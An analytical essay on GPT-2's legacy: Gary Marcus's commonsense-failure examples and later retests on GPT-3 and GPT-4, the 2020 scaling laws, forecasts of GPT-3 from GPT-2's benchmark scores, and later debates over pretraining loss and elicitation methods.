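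Marcus then gave examples of GPT-2's failures. In its output, two trophies plus one more made five, and four plates with one cookie on each made 24 cookies. When Marcus had posted similar errors on Twitter in October 2019, Facebook's chief AI scientist said they were peculiar to numbers, so Marcus added prompts without any. He tried five places that he expected to be rarer in the training text. GPT-2's completions had someone from Mykonos speaking fluent Creole, someone from Hamburg speaking fluent English, and people from Cleveland and Trenton speaking fluent Spanish. Only the completion for Figueres, in Spain, was right. He ran one prompt about a man from Delphi three times, and the man's likely language came out as Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic". Another prompt stated that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield. GPT-2's completion was that Peter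 had not known until tonight that Susan was a ghost.

The one overall figure Marcus gave was GPT-2's score of about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he had presented in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. His essay doesn't give the number of items or a human score, so readers can conclude little more than that GPT-2 got most of the items wrong.

He concluded from this that the experiment in Locke's hypothesis had "so far" failed, even though empiricism had "been given every advantage in the world". He thought it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

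The claim that GPT-2 failed these questions is well supported. Marcus got similar results from a second online version of the model, and nobody in the later arguments disputed the outputs. How often it failed is less clear. GPT-2 chooses its words partly at random, so a single wrong continuation shows only that the right one was not certain. In one of three runs, GPT-2 correctly said that the man from Delphi spoke Greek.

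### The same prompts, put to GPT-3

GPT-3, a far larger successor, became available to some testers in mid-2020. In *GPT-3*, Gwern reported better results when he tried Marcus's prompts on the model that summer. He also argued that a bad answer cannot prove that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, because a different prompt or sampling setting may bring it out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, used GPT-3 through a text-adventure game. He set up a scene in which the player questions the physicist Stephen Hawking, with GPT-3 writing Hawking's lines. Hawking said that an anvil would crush your foot and that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle would kill you. He counted two cookies on two plates, but eight on three plates with one cookie each. GPT-3 then wrote the player's next line, which corrected the answer to three. Kokotajlo decided that Marcus had been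 wrong and that GPT-3 had some common sense, though less than an adult. He also said it had handled all the questions well, which is hard to reconcile with the eight cookies. A reader who tried four plates with two cookies each needed 20 attempts to get the right answer.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were unimpressed by GPT-3. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts. One prompt in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) was a story in which someone with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis anticipated the response from defenders and showed that a longer prompt, offering a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, got the right answer. They objected that a user has "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. This is a good reply to anyone who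 wants to rely on GPT-3, but it is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, which was the point Gwern had raised.

The article printed six failures. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which Marcus and Davis put online, gives the full record of 157 runs of about 80 prompts. They later counted 71 of these runs as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. A reader of the article alone would hardly guess that GPT-3 had succeeded about as often as it failed.

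### Alexander's retest

The best-known retest came in June 2022. For *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the newest version of GPT-3 the exact wording of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed.

| Prompt, shortened | GPT-2 (2020) | GPT-3 version (2022) | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another: total | Five | Three | Right |
| Four plates, one cookie on each: total | 24 | 4 | Right |
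| Keys left in a pub, owner went home: keys are now | On an "old genie" in an English tower | In my purse | Wrong |
| Bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving | Drops of beer | A third of a litre of water | Wrong |
| Drink hydrochloric acid by the bottle and you will | Get sick of it fast | Probably die | Right |
| Drop an anvil on your foot and it will | Cramp up | Bleed | Doubtful |
| Grew up in Mykonos, speaks fluent | Creole | Greek | Right |
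| Grew up in Trenton, speaks fluent | Spanish | Spanish | Doubtful |
| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent | English | German | Right |

That makes five right answers, or seven if marked leniently. Alexander thought some of the remaining errors were the fault of the prompts. Americans rarely tell one another that they speak fluent English, so a person from Trenton, New Jersey, who boasts of being fluent in something may well mean Spanish. The model's continuation had the speaker call herself a proud Latina. When he asked instead for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, it answered English. He thought the prompt about the keys was also misleading, because "now" suggests that they have moved. His first rewording still got a doubtful answer ("gone"), but when he asked a plain question, the model answered that the keys were on the table in the bar.

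Alexander was probably right in 2022 that Spanish was an acceptable answer for Trenton, but GPT-2 had given the same answer in 2020. By that standard, its answer for Cleveland was acceptable too, and GPT-2 would have got three of Marcus's five places right instead of one.

OpenAI might also have trained the new version on Marcus's examples. Alexander checked this by trying a similar prompt of his own for each one, and reported that it was not the explanation, though he did not print those answers. His test does not establish the claim in his title that "AI Size Solves Flubs", because the version he used was not just larger than GPT-2. OpenAI had also trained it further to follow instructions. The summer 2020 results from the original GPT-3 are better evidence about the effect of size.

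He then did the same with six prompts from the 2020 article on GPT-3, and gave the new version 4.5 out of 6. In its answers, the juice drinker no longer died. The lawyer still went to court in a bathing suit, though the model now added that this was not normal court attire.

Davis spotted a flaw in this method: Alexander had tested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could find improvement but never deterioration. The problem is worse when answers are partly random, because some failures will come right on a second try even if nothing has changed. If a model has the same chance p of answering each prompt correctly, the chance of at least k right answers out of n is

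Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. GPT-3 had succeeded in 45% of the runs in 2020. At that rate an unchanged model would get four or more of the six failed prompts right about one time in four. This overstates the role of luck, since failures cluster on the harder prompts, but 4.5 out of 6 is still thin evidence of progress. The nine GPT-2 prompts hold up better. At the 20.6% that GPT-2 scored on Marcus's benchmark, five or more right out of nine would happen by luck only about 2% of the time.

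Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran the better test, giving the new version 80 prompts, including ones the old version had got right. The success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, and some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs were on a log after two of the six left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

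Their marking was strict. When asked about a diner who has soup but no spoon, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, or failing that for a fork or a straw, and they marked this as a failure because of the fork. They also wrote that bizarre answers had become much rarer, which a count of successes mostly misses. Still, theirs is the only one of these retests that could have shown GPT-3 doing worse than GPT-2, so it should count for more than Alexander's six prompts.

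*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, reports that GPT-4, the next model, answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's post correctly when told to keep its answers short. By then the prompts had been on the internet for up to three years, some with correct answers beside them. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained on them deliberately. Another changed two of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorized the answers, although two prompts are very few. Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data, so nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures.

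### From a failed item to a limit of the method

In January 2020 Marcus had written "so far", which left room for later models to do better. In 2022 he made a stronger claim in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He agreed with Alexander that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He thought the models still had no internal picture of how the world works, and that more text would not give them one. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day.

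In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to find plenty of failures too, but he disagreed about what the failures would prove. If GPT-2 could solve 20% of all the reasoning problems one might give a person, and GPT-3 could solve 40%, he asked, why should some later model not reach 100%? Marcus had not named a kind of problem that such models would never solve. Alexander did not claim to know that the improvement would continue, and he called himself "close to 50-50" on whether bigger networks would develop a model of the world unaided. He objected that Marcus seemed to have ruled it out.

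Alexander has the stronger argument. A failed question shows what one model did with one prompt. To show a limit of the method, a critic needs either a type of question that models keep getting wrong as they grow, or a reason in the design why they must. One commenter on the GPT-4 post argued that if some class of problems will always be hard for these models, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing. Another commenter defended Marcus's habit of finding new failures each time, on the grounds that nobody has an agreed list of what human intelligence consists of, so finding abilities that a model lacks may be the only test there is. This is a reasonable answer to someone who says that a model already matches people, but it doesn't help predict what the next model will do.

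The 2020 essay had a further weakness that readers could have noticed at the time. Its conclusion depends on empiricism having had "every advantage". But if GPT-2 was an experiment on Locke's hypothesis, OpenAI stopped it while, according to its own paper, the model's predictions were still improving with more training.

Marcus had once made an argument based on how neural networks are designed, and a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist had already turned it against him at the end of December 2019, in an essay defending GPT-2. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus had shown that some simple networks cannot extend a rule to inputs that never varied in training. Training adjusts each connection in proportion to the signal that passes through it, so if an input is zero in every training example, the connection keeps its random starting value. Networks can avoid this by using the same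 connections at many positions, so that what they learn in one place applies in the others. Nostalgebraist accepted the 2001 argument but denied that it applied to newer designs such as GPT-2's. GPT-2 handled syntax well, and Marcus had said that syntax needs structured representations. Nostalgebraist argued that linguists should have been asking which of their theories GPT-2 had refuted, and that several of the best-known linguists were ignoring it.

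A year later nostalgebraist reviewed the essay and took some of it back. Two OpenAI papers from 2020 had made it much less likely that the transformer, GPT-2's type of network, was specially suited to language. He had also exaggerated how much modern networks resemble what Marcus wanted in 2001, partly because he liked the irony. Marcus had wanted designers to build in a lot of human knowledge about language, and nobody had. Nostalgebraist kept his main point, that GPT-2 is valuable evidence about language. He had also become harsher about Marcus, and now expected him to keep the same view whatever the models did.

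### Prediction and understanding

Marcus's claim that prediction isn't understanding was a reply to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had told The New Yorker that a machine with enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus argued that people understand many sentences they could not have predicted. Shakespeare's audience, for example, may have been surprised when he compared someone to a summer's day, but they understood him.

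The Shakespeare example shows that understanding does not require perfect prediction, but Sutskever's claim was that perfect prediction would be enough for understanding. Marcus's trophy example is a better objection to that claim. A program can learn that a number comes next without working out what is on the table, as GPT-2 evidently did. But to predict the right number, for any number of trophies and any wording, a program would have to count them or do something equivalent. Sutskever's claim may therefore be true, but it implies very little about GPT-2, whose predictions were far from perfect.

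Steven Pinker, the psycholinguist who had dismissed GPT-2's prose in 2019, joined the argument in 2022 and separated two questions that the others had conflated. Engineers want to know whether larger networks will keep improving, while cognitive scientists want to know whether people produce language the way these networks do. A network's errors are only part of the evidence on the second question. GPT-3 had trained on about half a trillion words, which Pinker put at some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children manage well after about three years. Even a flawless successor, he argued, would not show that the human mind works like GPT. On the engineering question, he doubted that each new model would avoid the last one's blunders, though he admitted that his intuitions about what these networks could do had already proved wrong. GPT-4 later avoided the blunders in Alexander's post.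 That improvement does not affect the gap between a child's three years and GPT-3's 10,000, which is probably the strongest nativist argument from the debate.

Alexander tried to blur the line between understanding and not understanding. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a model of the world. One child's score is only an anecdote, but it makes it harder to treat wrong answers as proof that a mind understands nothing. Marcus had treated GPT-2's wrong answers that way when he wrote that it understood human relationships no better than ELIZA, a keyword-matching chatbot from 1966. Philosophers have not settled the question for much stronger programs either. *Has AI Succeeded* (Rapaport, 2026) describes people who agree that language models have passed the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation,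 but disagree about whether the models are intelligent.

### Marcus and his critics in 2025 and 2026

Marcus's general view changed little up to 2025. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever people can. In a New York Times essay that year, quoted in Simanaitis Says (2025), he called language models "souped-up statistical regurgitation machines" that still did not fully understand the concepts they encountered. He has said in a World Science Festival talk that it was "always obvious" that more data would make the models better, but in August 2020 he and Davis had written that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit".

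Marcus's critics answered that his examples kept going out of date. Benjamin Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, followed Marcus's lists of failures from GPT-2 onwards. Todd pointed to reasoning models, which work through a problem and check their steps before answering. They do much better on such tasks, and they are still language models, with a lot of extra reinforcement learning (training by reward). The best systems are no longer trained only to predict text, but they are still large networks that learn nearly everything from data, so whether they refute Marcus depends on which of these descriptions defines a model "of this kind".

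Marcus's reaction to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. The model had scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out how unfamiliar environments behave, and 99% with a different software set-up. The test's organisers reported that it kept compact symbolic notes on each environment. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building symbolic models of a world, as he had long said AI must. He has a point if the notes account for its performance. But in 2020 he had argued for building such structure in from the start. If Astra learned to write its notes in training, the result also supports Locke's side. Marcus himself complained that OpenAI had explained little about how the system works.

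That autumn Marcus was more willing to acknowledge large achievements than to say what they meant. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI, or might not generalise beyond fields where a computer can check the answer. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. Nine days earlier, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) had based his case against the industry mainly on unreliability and cost.

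By 2023, the old prompts, such as counting cookies, no longer showed differences between models. Marcus has had a better test since the end of 2024, when he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on ten much harder tasks, chosen before anyone knew how later models would do on them. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no AI had completed any of them.

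## How larger models changed the meaning of GPT-2's results

In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, that GPT-2's way of doing tasks still gave results "far inferior to fine-tuning". They cited its 4% on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and its score of 55 on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, where the best system was by then more than 35 points ahead. They also listed GPT-2 among a series of language models that had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion. Each increase had brought improvements, so they thought it plausible that a much larger model would do much better at tasks nobody had trained it for.

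Both readings of the scores are fair. A single score measures how well one model did. If it comes from a series of models that differ mainly in size, it also helps show how fast scores rise with size. A low score can matter more than a high one if it belongs to a series that improves faster.

Later models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, changed how GPT-2's score looks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, while random guessing gets 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and in 2025 GPT-4.1 reached 90.2%, close to the practical ceiling of about 93% that errors in the questions impose. On its own, GPT-2's score suggests that it knew next to nothing, but alongside the later scores it looks like the start of a long improvement. To judge the verdicts of 2019, we need to know how much of that improvement people could have predicted from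 the early results alone.

### The power law of January 2020

Eleven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave the first precise answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models on an extended version of GPT-2's training text, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about as many as the largest GPT-2. They measured each model's loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity. A perplexity of 4 is a loss of 1.39, and perfect prediction has a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

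When they gave the models plenty of text and trained them until they had almost stopped improving, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L is the loss on text held back from training. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and token positions. N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, whose value depends on how the text is divided into tokens. The exponent, 0.076, sets how quickly the loss falls as N grows. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

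For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, or a perplexity of about 10. For 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, it gives a loss of 1.60, or a perplexity of about 5. Making the model 117 times as large removes only 30% of the loss, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The returns diminish steeply but at a steady rate, so a company can estimate how much improvement its spending will bring.

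Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amounts of training text and computation. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Although the models had trained only on web pages, their predictions of books and Wikipedia articles improved in step with their predictions of web pages. For ten times the computation, the team recommended a model about five times as large and only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

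The team saw no sign of the trend ending at the largest sizes they tried, but they wrote that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their law also predicts only the loss, so it can't be used to work out which questions a model with a loss of 1.6 will answer correctly.

### GPT-3 on GPT-2's tests

GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters. Brown and colleagues tested it with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

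| Test | Largest GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage: accuracy | 63.24% | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| LAMBADA: perplexity | 8.63 | 3.00 | 3.35 | 1.92 |
| Penn Treebank: perplexity | 35.76 | 20.50 | – | – |
| CoQA: F1 | 55 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions: exact match | 4.1% | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |

GPT-3 did better on every test, but some of the comparisons are less direct than they look. GPT-2's prompts for Natural Questions contained worked examples, so its 4.1% should be compared with GPT-3's few-shot score. Its 63.24% on LAMBADA depended on the filter against words unlikely to end a sentence. Brown and colleagues mention that others had used such filters but don't describe using one themselves. They also left out most of GPT-2's other prediction tests, because GPT-3's training text contained Wikipedia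 and much of the One Billion Word dataset. A bug in their clean-up left parts of other tests in the training text, including a significant minority of LAMBADA, but they estimated that this had a negligible effect on the LAMBADA score.

GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in more than size. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens from a much broader collection of text and doubled the context window from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. OpenAI had removed Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training text, but it trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over. This matters for Natural Questions, which Brown and colleagues thought leaned towards fine details found on Wikipedia.

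*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, also reports results for seven smaller models trained in the same way. The one with 1.3 billion parameters is a rough control because it is slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2. With 64 examples in the prompt, it answered 9.7% of Natural Questions correctly, more than twice GPT-2's 4.1%. Size cannot explain that gain, which may have come from Wikipedia in the training data, longer training or a better prompt. Going from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters then roughly tripled the score, to 29.9%. Size therefore accounts for most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but not all of it.

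GPT-3 also lowered opinions of what GPT-2 could do. Radford and colleagues had presented the ability to do tasks from few or no examples as their main finding, but *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described it as "mostly absent in the much smaller GPT-2". So a reader in 2021 could reasonably think that GPT-2 was more important than most people had realised, even though it was less capable than its makers had suggested.

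### A forecast with a ruler

LAMBADA allows a direct test of how much GPT-2's own scores could have told a forecaster in February 2019. Radford and colleagues had described the improvement as log-linear, which means a straight line on a chart of accuracy against the logarithm of size. Accuracy rose by 17.25 points between the 117M and 1542M models, which differ in size by a factor of 13, or 1.12 powers of ten. That is 15.4 points for each tenfold increase. GPT-3 is another 2.05 powers of ten larger, so a straight line through those two models gives

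63.24 + 15.4 × 2.05 ≈ 95%

The gains had been shrinking, however, so a more careful forecaster might have used only the two largest models. Between them, accuracy rose 10.2 points per tenfold increase in size, which projects to about 84%.

The right comparison for these forecasts is GPT-3's zero-shot score of 76.2%, because GPT-2 had no worked examples on this test. That score is 8 points below the careful forecast and 19 below the bold one. GPT-3's few-shot score of 86.4% makes the second forecast look excellent, but GPT-3 was given worked examples to reach it.

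The few-shot score came from a different prompt format. A LAMBADA passage doesn't indicate that the missing word is the last in its sentence, so a language model often predicts a word that could continue the sentence instead. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises and included several solved ones in the prompt. This raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered that of their smallest model from 42.7% to 22.0%. A researcher who had tried the format on a small model in 2019 would probably have dropped it.

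A longer series of models would not have made the straight line accurate either. Among Brown and colleagues' models, zero-shot accuracy rose from 42.7% at 125 million parameters to 63.6% at 1.3 billion. A line through those two points reaches 107% at 175 billion. The gains kept shrinking, and the last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, added only 3.7 points.

Perplexity shows even more clearly how much a projection depends on the kind of line used. GPT-2's perplexity on LAMBADA fell from 35.13 for the smallest model to 10.87 and then 8.63 for the two largest. The table gives the perplexity that different lines project for a 175-billion-parameter model.

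| What the forecaster plots against the logarithm of size | Line through smallest and largest GPT-2 | Line through the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −40 | −6 |
| Logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Logarithm of the loss, as in the power law | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so three of the six answers are impossible. A power law keeps the loss above 0, and therefore the perplexity above 1, because it shrinks the loss by a constant factor each time the model size is multiplied by a given amount. The power law through the two largest models gives almost exactly GPT-3's zero-shot perplexity of 3.00.

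The close match is partly luck. If the 762M model's perplexity had been 10.5 instead of 10.87, the same method would have given 3.3, and GPT-3 was also trained on different text. The forecast is also much easier to make now than it was then, because the GPT-2 paper's term "log-linear" points towards the straight lines that fail.

GPT-2's scores justified expecting a larger model to predict text considerably better, but they were not enough to predict how much better it would do on a particular test. They also gave no indication that a large model would benefit from worked examples that made a small model's results worse, and this benefit turned out to be one of the most useful things about GPT-3.

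### Who expected this in 2019

OpenAI's own paper came closest to a forecast in 2019. Radford and colleagues called their findings "a promising path" towards systems that learn tasks from examples in ordinary text. They noted that the improvement with size continued past a billion parameters, but did not say how far it would go. They also wrote that it was unclear whether more data and a larger model would be enough to make up for an inefficiency in GPT-2's design when they fine-tuned it. GPT-2 uses only the text before a word to predict it, while Google's BERT uses the text on both sides, which BERT's results had shown to be more efficient.

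The blogger Scott Alexander, who later retested Marcus's prompts, was more confident. In February 2019 he argued that GPT-2 was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, mainly because he thought that intelligence is essentially prediction, so a program that gets better at predicting is getting more intelligent. He didn't think highly of the text itself. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, he concluded that the best AI of 2019 was about as good as "a brain running at 5% capacity". He was right about the direction, but his comparison includes no size or date, so later events could hardly have refuted it.

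Gwern, who had been fine-tuning GPT-2 to write poetry, admitted that he had been too cautious. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020, he wrote that GPT-3 had surprised him. Several companies had released larger models since GPT-2, and their results had made him think that the gains from scaling were starting to shrink. He had expected that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify building larger models.

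Others publicly drew the same conclusion from the same models. Brown and colleagues quote critics who had noticed that a doubling in size between two recent record-holders on LAMBADA had improved accuracy by only 1.5 points, and who concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Their figures were sound. The better of the two models had 17 billion parameters and scored 68.0%. At 1.5 points per doubling, a model with 175 billion parameters would reach about 73%. GPT-3's zero-shot score was 76.2%, so this pessimistic extrapolation came closer than either of the lines through GPT-2's scores. The critics were wrong to assume that a slow rise on one test meant there was little to gain overall.

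### The first reactions to GPT-3

Many people did not see GPT-3 as a vindication when it appeared. According to Gwern, researchers showed "remarkably little interest", and what public discussion there was was mostly dismissive. Marcus and Davis criticized GPT-3's common sense that summer.

Some of GPT-3's scores supported the sceptics. Its best result on Natural Questions was 29.9%, while a fine-tuned version of Google's T5 got 36.6% with 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many. GPT-3 also trailed the best fine-tuned systems at choosing the endings of stories, and did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. A researcher who wanted the highest score on a given task still had good reason to fine-tune a smaller model.

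Gwern thought the standard tests failed to capture what GPT-3 could do. In his view, nothing in its results on Penn Treebank or LAMBADA would have led anyone to expect the jokes, poems and working computer code that people were getting out of it. He was judging partly by samples, which are prone to selection bias. But his complaint fits the LAMBADA results, where changing the prompt made more difference than increasing the model's size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters.

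He was much worse at predicting how people would respond. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Opinion was already changing by February 2021, when *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) described a workshop on the subject. Participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come just from enlarging the model and its training data, and several expected abilities to keep improving in much larger models.

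### Whether GPT-2 proved scaling

Earlier work makes it hard to argue that GPT-2 proved that scaling works. Other researchers had been enlarging language models since at least 2016. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues published what Radford and colleagues called a thorough analysis of how the performance of various networks changes with their size and the amount of data. Radford and colleagues wrote that their own trends looked similar but were "much noisier".

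GPT-2 extended the trend in this earlier work beyond a billion parameters and showed improvement on tasks that nobody had trained the model to do, such as translation. The second result was the main novelty, because it suggested that improving a model's predictions would also give it other abilities. But four models spanning a 13-fold range in size are limited evidence for a general law. Kaplan and colleagues' models varied in size by a factor of about two million.

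OpenAI then tested its published scaling formula by spending heavily on GPT-3, a model far outside the range in which anyone had checked it. Brown and colleagues found that the loss continued to follow a power law in training computation for another two orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. If any model deserves to be called the proof of scaling, it is GPT-3, but GPT-2 had made the experiment look worth funding.

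### How much later progress came from size

OpenAI still defends the idea behind GPT-2. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that most methods in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on code from the company's own codebase before the models went through any later stages of training.

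Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since then. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve. They are good evidence for that, but weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because OpenAI plotted the losses against the date and not the number of parameters, and a newer model can be better without being larger.

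Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that the loss is an excellent research tool but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things.

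Loss can miss large differences in general ability. In oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of general ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained heavily in this way. GPT-2 had no such stage of training, and nothing in its results pointed to one.

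Better algorithms have also let companies get more out of the same computation. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which means that after two years a company could reach the same level of ability with about a thirty-sixth of the computation. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of the growth in what models can do in recent years. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that this total includes reinforcement learning, and a commenter pointed out that Kaplan had said only "most", so the strongest models may have used more.

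Even so, 10²⁶ is a very large number of operations. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3 that comes to

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³

A model trained with 10²⁶ operations used about 300 times as much computation as GPT-3. Companies have kept scaling up while their methods improved, and Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

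It may not be possible to divide the credit cleanly between better algorithms and larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improved algorithms help little or not at all in small models but a great deal in large ones. His invented example is a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a much larger one. The technique is hardly worth having in the small run, but the larger run needs four times as much compute without it. Both deserve credit for the result, and how much each gets depends on which is counted first.

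GPT-2's contribution to later models is hard to measure. OpenAI reused its design almost unchanged in GPT-3, and the rise in GPT-2's scores with model size gave the company a reason to pay for a model a hundred times as large. But the reinforcement learning that put o1 so far ahead of GPT-4o came from other research, as did much of the efficiency that Kaplan describes.

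## What later methods found in the same model

GPT-2's parameters have not changed since OpenAI trained them, so any ability found in it since without further training was already there in February 2019. Researchers use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's abilities. They can do this by changing the prompt, the rule for choosing words or the software around the model. Fine-tuning often counts as elicitation too, although it changes the parameters and may add new abilities. If the first testers found only a small part of what GPT-2 could do, some of the judgements made in 2019 were wrong about the model itself, regardless of what later models could do.

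### Two changes in the original paper

In OpenAI's own paper, Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on LAMBADA, which requires guessing the last word of a passage. Most of the largest model's mistakes were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. For example, if the sentence was "She turned round and thanked ..." and the missing word was a name, GPT-2 might predict "the", as in "thanked the driver". When they filtered out stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of", accuracy rose from 52.66% to 63.24%.

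The filter did not change GPT-2's probabilities. In roughly one passage in ten, the right word had ranked just behind a stop word. The filter raised accuracy by 10.6 points, more than the 7.8-point gap between the published scores of the 345M and 1542M models. Without the filter, GPT-2 would have missed the accuracy record of 59.23%. The system that held the record also had help, because it chose only among words in the passage. The same restriction would have hurt GPT-2, because 19% of the answers do not appear in the passage.

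In the summarising test, adding the cue "TL;DR:" after a news article raised GPT-2's score from 15.03 to 21.40. Part of a news article is usually followed by more of the article, but "TL;DR:" makes a short version more likely, so the cue got GPT-2 to attempt the right task. It also doubled the overlap with human summaries in two-word sequences, from 4.03 to 8.27. Even with the cue, GPT-2 was not good at summarising, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 8.63 on that measure.

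### Choosing the next word

A language model produces only probabilities, so the tester has to choose a rule for turning them into text. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and has to continue "The dog chased the". The second column of the table gives the model's probabilities, and the remaining columns give each word's chance under three rules.

| Next word | Model's probability | Likeliest word only | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 85% |
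|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 50% | 100% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| ball | 25% | 0 | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| car | 15% | 0 | 0 | 16.7% |
| moon | 7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| of | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

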